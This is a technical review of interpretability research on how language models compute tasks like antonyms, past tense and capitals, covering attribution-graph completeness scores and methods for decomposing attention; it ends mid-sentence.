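The path of the task signal is clearest for past tense. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) studied how Gemma-2-2B infers a task from three or ten solved examples. Their five tasks included past tense and capitals but not antonyms. They used positions in the prompt as the units of the circuit, rather than features or heads. An edge from one position to another represents all the attention between them, across all layers and heads.

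To remove an edge, they replaced the keys and values that travel along it with ones from a prompt of random words. They started with a simple circuit in which each example's answer can attend only to its own question, and the last token can attend to all the answers and to the new verb. This circuit reached 93% accuracy on ordinary past-tense prompts, so each pair, such as "sing" and "sang", evidently provides enough information about the task on its own.

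For capitals, the same circuit kept less than 60% of the model's normal accuracy. Gemma-2-2B also needed attention from one example to the next, which mainly carried information about the type of word, such as country or city. If anything, capitals need more of this attention than past tense does, which doesn't fit a simple division where attention matters for inflection but not for facts.

Bakalova and colleagues then made the past-tense task harder by including verbs such as "put" and "spread", whose past tense is the same as the base form, so the examples could just as well demonstrate copying. When seven of the ten examples were ambiguous in this way, the full model still reached 95% accuracy, but the simple circuit fell to 56%, mostly because it copied the verb. A larger circuit with connections between examples reached 89.9%.

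When ambiguous examples are present, the clear examples seem to override the suggestion to copy by carrying a special signal, not by correcting the ambiguous examples. Replacing the signals from the ambiguous examples with signals from prompts that contained only one kind of example hardly changed accuracy. Replacing the signals from the clear examples with those from an entirely clear prompt reduced accuracy sharply.

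This matters for circuit overlap because "put" and "spread" are irregular verbs. An example verb's influence depends on the verbs around it. If researchers compared graphs for irregular verbs using prompts with different examples, some of the differences would come from how the model worked out what the task was.

The attention to earlier answers carried information about the task but apparently not about the particular words. Replacing this information with signals from other past-tense examples didn't reduce the model's accuracy. The heads also didn't favour examples that resembled the new verb, which classical induction heads would be expected to do. When the researchers used Todd and colleagues' method to find the top ten function-vector heads for each task, most of them belonged to this final step.

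The circuit doesn't show how the model gets from "sing" to "sang", because Bakalova and colleagues kept all the computation within each position, including every MLP layer. The past form could come from an MLP layer at the verb, an MLP layer at the last token, or a head between them. The MLP-layer vectors that Merullo and colleagues moved between prompts are still more direct evidence for this step. The heads for irregular verbs in the GPT-2 conjugation study may likewise carry a signal about the task or the subject rather than the verb form.

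#### The same signal as features

Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) used SAE features to study in-context learning in Gemma-2-2B. They started from task vectors, which resemble function vectors. However, as *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) explains, researchers take task vectors directly from the residual stream, without selecting particular heads. Task vectors can therefore also contain what MLP layers have written.

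According to Bakalova and colleagues, the decomposition produced two kinds of features. Task-detection features are active on the solved examples and represent the task those examples demonstrate. Task-execution features are active at the last token, where the model has to apply the task. The circuit merges all the examples into one, so it can't show how the examples influence each other.

These features complicate the attention explanation. Heads may deliver the task signal, but once it is in the residual stream, an SAE can represent it and a feature circuit can include it. If all antonym prompts had the same execution feature, their graphs would share that node even with attention frozen. So the low overlap can't be explained just by heads carrying the signal. For attention to explain it, either the signal must act on attention patterns or the heads must do the mapping themselves.

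### Reversing the sentiment of a sentence

In *How Do LLMs Generate Contrastive Sentiments?*, Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert (2026) examined the separate roles of heads and MLP layers in more detail, using a task close to antonymy. They gave models the prompt "Positive: This movie is good. Negative: This movie is" and measured the logit of "bad" minus the logit of "good". They traced the contributions of individual heads and layers to this difference, mainly in GPT-2.

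Most attention layers favoured "good", and most MLP layers favoured "bad". The exceptions are informative:

- At the last token, head 5 in layer 7 gave 57% of its attention to the label "Negative" and favoured "bad". It passed information about the label to MLP layers 8 and 9.
- Head 7 in layer 9 gave 30% of its attention to "good" but also favoured "bad".
- Head 1 in layer 10 gave 54% of its attention to "good" and favoured repeating it.

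The second head could be acting as an antonym head, but it would have the same effect on the logit difference if it only suppressed "good". Converting its output into words would distinguish the two possibilities.

Nguyen and colleagues also found a path that starts in the first MLP layer at the word "Negative", runs through the layer 7 head, and ends in MLP layer 9 at the last token. Using transcoders, they found features for negative sentiment at the start of this path. In GPT-2, heads therefore appear to collect the label and the original word, and MLP layers appear to combine them. In Pythia-410M and Llama-3.2-1B, attention seemed to contribute more to the transformation itself, so the division in GPT-2 may not be typical.

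Intervening on the heads confirmed that they matter. When the researchers multiplied what the layer 7 head read from the label by increasingly large factors, GPT-2 chose the opposite sentiment more often. On real film reviews, where the model had to write the whole sentence, the share of outputs with the opposite sentiment rose from under 50% to over 90%. Multiplying what the layer 10 copying head read from "good" by a negative number also helped on the simple prompts, making it act something like an antonym head.

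But the task is easier than finding an antonym. The researchers paired positive adjectives with negative ones in many combinations, so the desired word was often not the opposite of the original. A model could do well by promoting negative adjectives in general, without using the original word at all. Results on this task therefore probably understate how much a real antonym question requires of a model.

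### Heads shared by 19 relations

*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (Zheng and Shi, 2026) gives another reason not to infer a shared computation from shared heads. Zheng and Shi studied how an irrelevant fact distracts Llama-3.1-8B. For example, in the prompt "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", the first sentence makes the model more likely to continue with "Tokyo".

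For each of 19 relations, they searched for the 80 heads whose removal best restored the model's preference for the right answer. The relations included capitals, colours and parts of objects, but no antonyms or inflected forms. They also searched for a single set of 80 heads using all the relations together.

On average, a set for a single relation shared 33 heads with the general set, compared with about six expected by chance (a Jaccard index of 0.26 against 0.04). Across the separate searches, 75 of the 80 general heads turned up at least once. Much of the apparent difference between relations came from heads that had almost no effect. On a scale where 1 means that the distraction is fully undone, the heads that few searches found scored 0.08, compared with 1.46 for the general set.

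Each set of heads worked best on the relation it came from, somewhat better than average on similar relations, and slightly worse than average on unrelated ones. Zheng and Shi describe each set as a mixture of general and more specific heads.

The general heads copy an earlier answer and apparently don't compute the relation. When the researchers disabled them on prompts without a distraction, the model still completed relations almost as well. An experiment on antonyms could easily find heads like these. If every prompt contained a solved pair such as "hot: cold", the shared heads might respond to the format or to the earlier answer. Disabling them on a prompt with no examples would be a simple way to test this.

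### Task signals and word pairs

On current evidence, attention heads carry the task signal for antonyms, past tense and capitals. Evidence that heads also compute the mapping comes mostly from antonyms in small models, and no experiment described here shows a head that turns "go" into "went".

Antonyms might nevertheless depend on attention patterns more than the other two relations do. The task signal for antonyms is the same for every word, but a fixed push from "hot" towards "cold" would be wrong when the prompt word is "cold". If the model otherwise tends to repeat the prompt word, the signal has to interact with that word nonlinearly. It could do this by changing attention patterns, for instance by activating an antonym head, or by combining with the word in an MLP layer. A graph with frozen attention can represent only the interaction in the MLP layer.

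Capitals don't have this problem. Suppose the residual stream for "Japan" gives "yen" a logit of 4, "Tokyo" 3 and "Paris" 0. A signal that adds 5 to every capital city raises "Tokyo" to 8 and "Paris" to 5, so "Tokyo" has the highest logit. The signal can be the same for every country because the stream already gives higher logits to words connected with the country in question. A "say a capital" feature could work this way, and such a feature is easy to see in a graph.

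Past tense should behave like capitals in this respect, since one signal can promote all past-tense forms. The argument is therefore a reason to expect low feature overlap for antonyms but not for irregular verbs. If irregular verbs also share little circuitry, the cause is more likely something else, such as separate MLP features for each verb.

These arguments concern what a model could do. Llama-3.1-8B would be a good model for testing them, because researchers have already found both lexical task heads for antonyms and a neuron for state capitals in versions of it. One could insert the "opposite" signal with attention free to change and again with attention frozen, then do the same with the "cities" signal. If antonyms depend more on attention patterns than capitals do, freezing should weaken the "opposite" signal much more than the "cities" signal.

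## How much of a computation feature circuits account for

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a computation their attribution graphs account for. Both scores depend on error nodes and leave out how the model determines where to attend, so a graph of how the model produces an antonym could score well even if attention was the most important part of the computation.

### Error nodes

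At every layer and token position, the MLP produces a vector $y$ and the transcoder predicts a vector $\hat{y}$. The error node is the difference, $y - \hat{y}$. For a given prompt, the method adds this difference back as a constant, so the output exactly matches the original model's. This match is not evidence that the features explain anything, because it would still be exact if the transcoder predicted zero everywhere and the error nodes supplied the whole MLP output.

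Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path traced back from the output stops when it reaches one. The two scores measure how often that happens.

### The replacement score and the completeness score

Both scores use the matrix $N$ from the pruning method, in which the absolute weights of the edges into each node add up to 1. The scores can be understood by imagining a random walk backwards from the output, where the chance of following an edge equals its weight in $N$. Every walk ends at a prompt token or an error node.

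The replacement score is the probability that the walk ends at a prompt token. The completeness score is the share of all steps that don't land on an error node. If $I_t$ is the influence of node $t$ on the output (1 for the output itself) and $\epsilon_t$ is the share of its input that comes from error nodes, then

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_t I_t\,(1-\epsilon_t)}{\sum_t I_t}$$

A graph for "the opposite of hot" might have a single chain from the token "hot" through two features to the output "cold", with an error node feeding into each step.

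| Node | Input from the previous node in the chain | Input from error nodes | Influence on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output "cold" | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Feature "say cold" | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Feature "hot" | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.675 |

The walk reaches the token only if it avoids the error nodes at all three steps:

$$\text{replacement} = 0.90 \times 0.75 \times 0.80 = 0.54$$

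$$\text{completeness} = \frac{1 \times 0.90 + 0.90 \times 0.75 + 0.675 \times 0.80}{1 + 0.90 + 0.675} \approx 0.82$$

The completeness score counts each explained step, even on a path that is only partly explained, while the replacement score counts only paths that are explained from start to finish. Here the error nodes account for 46% of the influence on the output, even though they supply at most a quarter of the input to any node.

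This share differs from a share of the logit because the scores use absolute weights. For example, edges of +5 and −4 into the same node count as 56% and 44% of its input, although together they add only 1.

### Reported values

Ameisen and colleagues compare two kinds of dictionary, each with 10 million features, on the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone".

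| Dictionary | Completeness | Replacement | Influence of error nodes (1 − replacement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

The large gap in replacement probably comes from path length, because a longer path is more likely to reach an error node. On the Copenhagen analogy, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. If features explained 80% of the input at each step, 60% of the influence would remain after 2.3 steps and 44% after 3.7.

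The reconstruction error makes the model's replacement look better than the replacement score does. The same cross-layer transcoder has an average normalised error of about 11.5%, yet error nodes account for 39% of the influence on "telephone". Errors accumulate along a path, and a small error can have a large effect if later layers are sensitive to it.

Those scores are for the full graph, but researchers usually read a pruned one. Completeness falls further if the removed nodes count as errors. On an acronym prompt, the completeness score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with the 55 nodes left by the default pruning setting, and 0.58 with 27 nodes.

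A harder test leaves out the error nodes and runs the model with the transcoder in place of every MLP layer. With the largest transcoder, the 18-layer model gave the same top prediction as the original in 50% of cases. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, which excludes very easy predictions but also all of the model's mistakes.

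Lindsey and colleagues estimate that graphs give satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate is the researchers' own judgement, so a graph could have a high replacement score and still fail to satisfy them.

### What the scores leave out

The replacement and completeness scores treat the original model's attention patterns as given. An edge that passes through an attention head counts as fully explained if it starts at a feature or a token, even if nothing in the graph explains why the head attended there.

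A model with no MLP layers shows the problem clearly. It has nothing for a transcoder to reconstruct, so its graphs would have no error nodes and both scores would be exactly 1 on every prompt. But in the "Aunt Sally" example, the graph would contain only direct edges from the prompt tokens to the output, and would leave out the reason the model produced "Sally".

In the test of top predictions, by contrast, the attention layers run normally, so the prediction can change if the transcoder's errors make a head attend to the wrong word. The test therefore checks whether the features preserve the information the heads use, but it doesn't explain the QK circuits, which are still the model's own.

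Ameisen and colleagues also checked whether small changes to the activations have the same effects in the graph's version of the model as in the original. They froze attention in both, so changes in attention could not cause a mismatch. One layer after the change, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), and the mismatch grew over further layers.

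A metric that included attention would have to measure at least two more things. The first is how much of each attention score comes from known features. An attention score depends on the query and key positions together, so it splits into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position. If features account for 80% of the query and 80% of the key, pairs of known features account for only about 64% of the score. The second is how these contributions differ across key positions, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A feature that adds 2 to the score of every position has no effect on where the head attends.

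The other is how much of a feature's effect depends on changes in attention. Let $\Delta$ be the drop in the answer's logit when researchers suppress the feature, measured once with attention free to change and once with attention frozen:

$$\text{share through attention} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{free}} - \Delta_{\text{frozen}}}{\Delta_{\text{free}}}$$

In the earlier invented example, suppressing the "opposite" feature lowers the push towards "cold" from 8.8 to 5 when attention can change and doesn't lower it at all when attention is frozen. The share is $(3.8 - 0)/3.8 = 1$, so the feature acts entirely through attention.

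The replacement score can still test whether the dictionary misses a step in finding antonyms. If it does, antonym graphs would score lower than capital graphs. Ameisen and colleagues published graphs for "The opposite of 'hot' is" and "The opposite of 'small' is" in the 18-layer model, so some of the graphs needed for this comparison already exist.

### A task that relies on MLP layers

If feature circuits varied between prompts mainly because they leave out attention, they should vary less on tasks that depend mostly on MLP layers. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* examines such a task in GPT-2 small. The model has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Hanna, Liu and Variengien showed in 2023 that a set of MLP neurons suppresses the years before the starting year and promotes the years after it.

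Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, about 79 of which were active per token. When the transcoder replaced the MLP layers, the model reached 59% token accuracy. The researchers built a graph for the 1711 prompt and selected the features with the strongest edges to the ten most likely answers. They then varied the starting year and measured which answers each feature promoted.

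The features only partly matched the earlier neurons. Some did promote later years, but they were often less sensitive to the starting year. One strongly promoted years above 60 almost regardless of where the war began. Others were much narrower:

- One contributed only for starting years between 06 and 14 and mainly promoted answers from 10 to about 30.
- Another contributed only when the starting year was 11.
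- A third favoured small numbers, which is the wrong direction for this task, yet it was among the more influential features.

Goodfire suspects that many similar narrow features exist for other starting years. If so, the graphs for 1711 and 1764 would share few of these features, even though the task is the same and relies heavily on MLP layers. That would support the explanation that MLP layers or their dictionaries split a task into many special cases. However, Goodfire did not measure the overlap, and selecting features from several prompts might have produced a cleaner circuit.

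One feature is more directly relevant to antonyms. It promoted even numbers after odd starting years, and in ordinary text it was most active just before the second half of a contrast, as in "pros and cons" or "right or wrong". Goodfire interprets it as a general feature for opposition. If that is right, a transcoder can learn a feature for "a contrasting word comes next", and antonym graphs could share it even with attention frozen, though the antonym itself would still have to come from elsewhere.

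The replication is a limited test of graph completeness because Goodfire reports neither a replacement score nor a completeness score and looked only at features at the last position. How attention moves the starting year to that position remains unknown, even for this task.

### Attribution to the first token

In their paper on *ADAG*, a system that describes circuits automatically, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much each input token contributed to the activation of MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They sampled 128 neurons from each layer, took the texts that activated each neuron most strongly, and calculated the contributions with attention frozen. In later layers, most of the attribution went to the beginning-of-string token, a special token that comes before every text.

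The first token contains no information about the prompt, because it is always the same and has no earlier tokens to attend to. Arora and colleagues suspect a connection with attention sinks, which are positions with little useful content that heads still attend to heavily. A common interpretation is that a head attends to the first token when it has no relevant information to move.

If so, the informative part is how much attention the head gives to the first token. Call this weight $A_{i1}$. The head adds

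$$A_{i1}\, W_O W_V\, x_1$$

to the stream at position $i$. Apart from normalisation, $x_1$ is the same in every text, so only $A_{i1}$ can vary from prompt to prompt. Frozen attention treats that weight as a constant and assigns the whole contribution to the token.

The same pattern in transcoder features could inflate the replacement score. A path that ends at the first token counts as explained because the first token is part of the prompt, even though that token cannot explain why "hot" leads to "cold".

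Arora and colleagues did not test the connection with attention sinks. A large contribution may also be uninformative. If heads gave the first token the same weight on every prompt, its contribution would act as a constant offset. Comparing that weight across prompts would show whether it is constant.

The researchers left this token out of their remaining analyses. Even then, the eight preceding tokens explained most of a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. Neurons in later layers depended increasingly on more distant tokens, whose information can reach them only through attention.

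### Model errors that head circuits miss

A circuit made of attention heads may also be incomplete. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) argue that a circuit should reproduce a model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. They tested this on IOI, the Alice and Bob task, where GPT-2 small occasionally picks the repeated name.

The table compares a circuit that researchers found by hand with three found by automated methods. Faithfulness, the average share of performance that a circuit preserves, can exceed 1. The researchers replaced everything outside a circuit with average values.

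| Circuit | Faithfulness | Same answer when the model is right | Same answer when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand, 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, 256–268 edges | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

This failure is hard to see in average scores because GPT-2 small makes a mistake on fewer than 1% of these prompts. A circuit that always gave the right name would match the model's answer more than 99% of the time but explain none of the model's errors.

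Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that were equally close calls, because errors are often close calls and these are harder to reproduce. The hand-found circuit still reproduced 94.9% of the correct answers and only 14.8% of the errors. On a task about completing Python documentation, however, one automatically found circuit reproduced errors slightly better than correct answers.

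The researchers searched for heads missing from the hand-found circuit, each at a specific position in the prompt. Their final extension added 63 of these position-specific nodes to the original 26. They tested both circuits on 26,000 new prompts, including 225 that the model got wrong. The original circuit reproduced 14.22% of the errors and the extended one reproduced 75.11%, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.34% to 98.93%.

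Adding any 63 nodes should bring some improvement, but random extensions of the same kind reproduced a median of 29.33% of the errors and at most 41.33%. The size of the gain depends on how the omitted heads' outputs are replaced. When the researchers used values from another prompt instead of an average, the share of reproduced errors rose from 40.89% to 60.89%.

The added heads work largely by changing where the original heads attend. They bring in information about other words, such as the object that one person gives to the other, which alters the signal that steers the name-copying heads away from the repeated name. Inserting only this altered signal into the queries of the original circuit's name heads reproduced 120 of the 137 errors that the extension had recovered.

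A second route runs through the keys. Five heads in the first layer change the representation of the correct name, which makes later heads less likely to retrieve it. Inserting only these changed keys reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

These are effects on attention patterns, so an attribution graph with frozen attention would also omit them. A component circuit can include them, but in this case researchers had left out the necessary heads because the circuit seemed to work without them. A published antonym circuit could be incomplete for the same reason. Comparing it with the capital circuit would then cover only the parts that matter when the model succeeds.

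The model's mistakes could also help distinguish the explanations for antonyms and irregular verbs. When a model answers "hot" instead of "cold", or "goed" instead of "went", a good circuit should produce the same wrong word. An attribution graph with its error nodes and frozen attention does so automatically. A useful test would be to remove the error nodes, recompute the attention patterns, and check which of the model's mistakes the graph still reproduces.

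## Methods for decomposing attention in trained models

A feature circuit that covers attention as well as MLP layers needs features for what the heads move between tokens and an explanation of why the heads attend where they do. Kamath and colleagues studied both in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a French antonym prompt. They traced the step from "small" to "large" to a limited set of heads and found that "opposite" features help direct those heads' attention. The result supports both parts of the explanation for this one word pair. None of the studies below repeats the analysis on many antonym pairs or reports a test on irregular verbs.

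### Features for what attention moves

An attention-output SAE rebuilds the combined output of all the heads in a layer from a few features. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues added such features to attribution graphs built with cross-layer transcoders. An edge that had summed every route through attention became a series of steps, each at a particular layer and position. In results they call preliminary, the researchers found the new graphs moderately easier to interpret. The improvement was smaller than they had expected because many attention features resembled ones already in the graph or were easy to guess from them.

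Adding these features would probably not raise the overlap between antonym prompts much, because a feature for "cold" in the output of an attention layer is as specific to one word pair as the "say cold" feature that follows it. They also would not reveal a shared head, because the mix of heads that produces a feature changes from prompt to prompt.

A multi-token transcoder gives each feature a fixed mix of heads. An encoder computes the activation $z_f(j)$ of feature $f$ at every earlier token $j$. A weighted mix of the layer's attention patterns then carries that activation to the current token $i$, where the feature writes a single direction $d_f$:

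$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_f d_f \sum_{j \le i} \Big(\sum_h \lambda_{f,h}\, A^h_{ij}\Big)\, z_f(j)$$

The head weights $\lambda_{f,h}$ are learned and can be negative. Suppose a feature has an activation of 5 on "hot" and weights of 0.8 and 0.5 on two heads. If these heads give "hot" 60% and 40% of their attention from the last token, the feature's strength there is $5 \times (0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4) = 3.4$.

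Jermyn and colleagues trained multi-token transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many of the features had clear attention patterns. One attended to surprising inputs, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s. Another followed the emotional tone of a text and changed sign where a negative sentiment was reversed. Reversing a tone is somewhat like antonymy, but it doesn't require the model to find a particular word.

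Because each feature writes only one direction, a head that maps a list of words must appear as many features. Luger and colleagues raise this problem for heads that copy words or continue sequences, and it would also apply to an antonym head. The steps from "hot" to "cold" and from "big" to "small" would be separate nodes, so the graphs for the two pairs could share neither node even if one head did all the mapping.

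Comparing head weights would be fairer. Jermyn and colleagues often found several induction features with almost identical head weights, and the features of an antonym head should cluster in the same way. But when they clustered all the features, the cluster sizes followed a smooth power law, so the data don't suggest a natural threshold for deciding which features belong to the same behaviour.

### Evidence for attention superposition

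If antonymy were in attention superposition, several heads would each compute part of it, and perhaps none would look like an antonym head on its own. To test for superposition, Jermyn and colleagues trained a version of the multi-token transcoder in which each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features as the original to reach the same error. Its features also attended more often between tokens with no apparent connection. Superposition would explain this, but so would two heads doing the same job, because a feature tied to one head leaves the other's output unexplained.

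In 2026, Luger and colleagues still suspected that some behaviours are spread over several heads but had no confirmed example from a real language model. They also point out that a head with several unrelated behaviours need not be in superposition, because it can write each behaviour in a different direction. A neuron writes in only one direction, so later layers need other neurons to distinguish its meanings.

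Behaviours may also span several layers. Jermyn and colleagues studied this with attention value SAEs, which reconstruct the value vectors of many heads together. They trained one on layer 4, one on layer 10 and one on both. At the same reconstruction error, the two-layer SAE needed about half as many active features as the two single-layer SAEs combined.

We would expect a saving of half if nearly every feature in one layer had a counterpart in the other. But the researchers picked these layers because they contained the clearest induction heads, and other pairs of layers may have less in common. Every token also has value vectors whether or not a head attends to it, so some of the saving may only reflect similar information about the same token in both layers.

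Jermyn and colleagues also asked whether the QK and OV conditions are coupled, meaning that where information moves depends on what it is. A coupled unit might attend to an adjective when the text asks for its opposite, and write that opposite. Without coupling, a general unit would attend to the adjective and carry any information about it.

They first compared multi-token transcoder features with SAE features passed through whichever head moved them most, and found the transcoder features only slightly easier to interpret. They then trained a model whose features had to work as an ordinary SAE while a second decoder learned to move them through heads. It did somewhat better than a single-head transcoder when very few features were active, but otherwise about as well or much worse, and its features were harder to interpret. The researchers concluded that the two conditions are probably coupled.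 If so, a dictionary trained without attention may lack the units that heads use.

### Low-rank sparse attention

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replaced each attention layer with thousands of small heads that learn their own attention patterns. They call the method low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa. Each unit reads one direction $w_v$ and writes one direction $w_o$:

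$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(w_v \cdot x_j), \qquad \text{output}_i = z_i\, w_o$$

In Llama-3.1-8B, Lorsa replaces the 32 heads in a layer with about 32,000 units, and only the 128 units with the largest $z_i$ are active at each token. In Pythia-160M, Lorsa units had automated interpretability scores similar to those of SAE features. They scored higher in six of 24 comparisons, lower in three and about the same in 15.

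About a quarter of the units were spread over several of the original heads. One Pythia-160M unit that predicts a repeated "you" corresponded almost equally to two heads in layer 5. Both heads perform induction, so they could be duplicating each other rather than jointly producing a behaviour that neither performs alone.

An arithmetic example shows how finely the method can divide a task. On "36+62=", three units move the first number to the last position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to last digits from 4 to 6, and one to last digits from 6 to 8. Only 36 satisfies all three. If the first number were 37, the unit for digits 4 to 6 would no longer respond, although the task would still be addition.

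Lorsa might divide an antonym head in a similar way, into units specific to particular words or groups of words. Since Lorsa keeps only the largest activations, it would discard a strongly negative one, so even "hot" to "cold" and "cold" to "hot" would probably need separate units.

Lorsa learns attention patterns but doesn't make them simple. Each QK circuit in Llama-3.1-8B serves 128 units and has 128 dimensions, because performance fell when He and colleagues used fewer dimensions. Lorsa also handles each layer separately, so it can't combine the parts of a behaviour spread over several layers. Early attempts to find units that set the queries or keys of later units failed.

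### The attention score as a sum over feature pairs

Multi-token transcoders use the model's own attention patterns, and attention-output SAEs start from what the heads have already written, so neither can explain why a head attends to "hot". One way to find out is to write the residual stream at both positions as a sum of features. The attention score then splits into contributions from pairs of features. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives the expansion, which in the notation used here is

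$$s_{ij} = \sum_a \sum_b z_a(i)\, z_b(j)\, G_{ab} + \text{bias terms}, \qquad G_{ab} = \frac{v_a^\top\, W_Q^\top W_K\, v_b}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $z_a(i)$ is the activation of feature $a$ at the current position, and $v_a$ is its decoder vector. $G_{ab}$ depends only on the trained weights. It is positive if the head's attention score increases when feature $a$ attends to feature $b$, and negative if the score decreases. When the features come from an SAE, further terms account for its reconstruction error.

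In a made-up example, the last token of "The opposite of hot is" has the active features "opposite" (activation 3) and "answer comes next" (activation 2). The token "hot" has the features "adjective" (activation 2) and "temperature" (activation 1). Each cell is the product of the two activations and $G_{ab}$.

| Query feature | Key feature "adjective" | Key feature "temperature" |
|---|---|---|
| "opposite" | 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 3 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.3 |
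| "answer comes next" | 2 × 2 × 0.2 = 0.8 | 2 × 1 × (−0.3) = −0.6 |

The score is 3.5, and most of it comes from "opposite" and "adjective" together. Removing the "opposite" feature lowers the score to 0.2.

How much removing "opposite" reduces the attention on "hot" depends on the scores of the other tokens. Suppose the only competitor is the opening token, whose score comes entirely from bias terms. If that score is 2.5, the attention on "hot" falls from 73% to 9%. If it is 0, the attention falls from 97% to 55%. A list of feature pairs for "hot" therefore explains its score but not how much attention it receives.

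Luger and colleagues studied a head that attends from a country to a city that doesn't belong there. In 98% of 185 sentences that each listed four cities from one country and one foreign city, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. The country's query vectors had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and about zero with those of other countries' cities. The foreign city receives attention because the head suppresses the country's own cities, so feature pairs for the foreign city alone would miss most of the explanation.

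The term that pairs a query feature with the key-side bias adds the same amount to the attention score at every key position, so the softmax cancels it. The term that pairs the query-side bias with a key feature doesn't cancel, because only some tokens have that feature. It makes the head favour certain tokens whatever the current token is.

The number of feature pairs is also a problem. With 50 active features at each position, every score has 2,500 terms. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, and a ten-token prompt has 55 pairs of positions, which makes 28.6 million terms. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) searches for short rules among such interactions, for example that one feature followed later by another makes a certain output more likely.

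Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce the number of feature interactions by training new query and key features, each of which could interact with only one partner. They first used single directions as features, but had difficulty matching the real attention patterns with a reasonable number of active features. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstructed attention, however many others were available. They suspected that single directions are too simple to reproduce the patterns and moved on to features with several dimensions.

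### QK attributions and head loadings

Kamath and colleagues call the terms of this expansion QK attributions and list them by size. To decide which heads to examine, they calculate how much each head contributes to an edge in the graph.

To make this manageable, they train an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and draw edges only between neighbouring layers. An edge from one token to another then passes through a single attention layer. The contribution of head $h$ to an edge from feature $s$ at position $j$ to feature $t$ at position $i$ is its head loading:

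$$L_h = a_s\, a_t\, A^h_{ij}\,\big(v_t^\top\, W_O^h W_V^h\, v_s\big)$$

This choice makes the MLP part of the graph harder to interpret, because its steps are no longer linear and may be specific to the prompt. The researchers had also tried multi-token transcoders and attention-output SAEs, but errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the attributions.

The method explains several graphs that were uninformative when attention was frozen. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that carry "Sally" to the second "Aunt" attend to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features in these heads' keys, the model predicted other typical names for aunts.

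Getting this effect required intervening on about 3–10% of the model's heads. Freezing the attention of all the other heads cut the number needed by more than half. The suspected reason is that later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. Disabling one antonym head could therefore have little effect even if the model normally relies on it.

In the multiple-choice question about the Second World War, the query-side bias makes the heads favour the correct answer by default. A query feature that represents being about to answer a multiple-choice question strengthens this preference. When the researchers weakened the "correct answer" features on 1945 and added them to another option, the model's answer changed. It is less clear how the model recognises 1945 as correct, because error nodes hide the inputs from other tokens.

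In one case, the difference between two prompts lies mainly in the attention heads. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In the graphs for both prompts, the deciding features receive strong input from features on "banana", and the small differences between these inputs don't explain the answers. One set of heads carries the information when the colour fits the object, and another carries it when the colour doesn't fit. Replacing yellow with red in the queries of these heads changed "Yes" to "No".

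The same heads also helped check whether 18 + 5 = 23, although the relevant features were about numbers instead of bananas and colours.

QK attributions describe individual prompts and may not reveal the general rule. They suggested that one head links the two parts of every year from 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues tested the years one by one, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

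The method also cannot automatically find the suppressed alternatives that determine a softmax's output. In models with rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys according to their position, the scores also contain positional information that the basic expansion leaves out.

### Low-dimensional signals in the QK circuit

Researchers can look for a few directions in a head's query and key spaces that account for most of a decision, instead of examining millions of feature pairs.

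Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, find these directions by comparing two sets of keys. In one set, the key matches the query in some chosen respect, such as belonging to the category the prompt asks about. In the other set, it does not. They average the product of query and key over each set and subtract:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k^\top \mid \text{match}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k^\top \mid \text{no match}\big]$$

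The main singular vectors of $\Delta C$ give the relevant directions on each side. In heads of Llama 3.1 8B that pick items of a requested category from a list, one direction was enough for each category tested. Swapping the keys' coordinates along five category directions moved much but not all of the attention from, say, fruits to animals, so other features also contributed.

In a task about which object is in which box, the position of the pair in the list took up two or three dimensions, and the identity of the object took up nine or ten. This let the researchers divide each attention score into parts due to position and identity, and an unexplained remainder. Their method doesn't require a dictionary of features, but someone has to decide beforehand what to look for.

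Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, don't need to choose a feature in advance. Their method, ACC++, starts with the singular value decomposition of a head's QK matrix:

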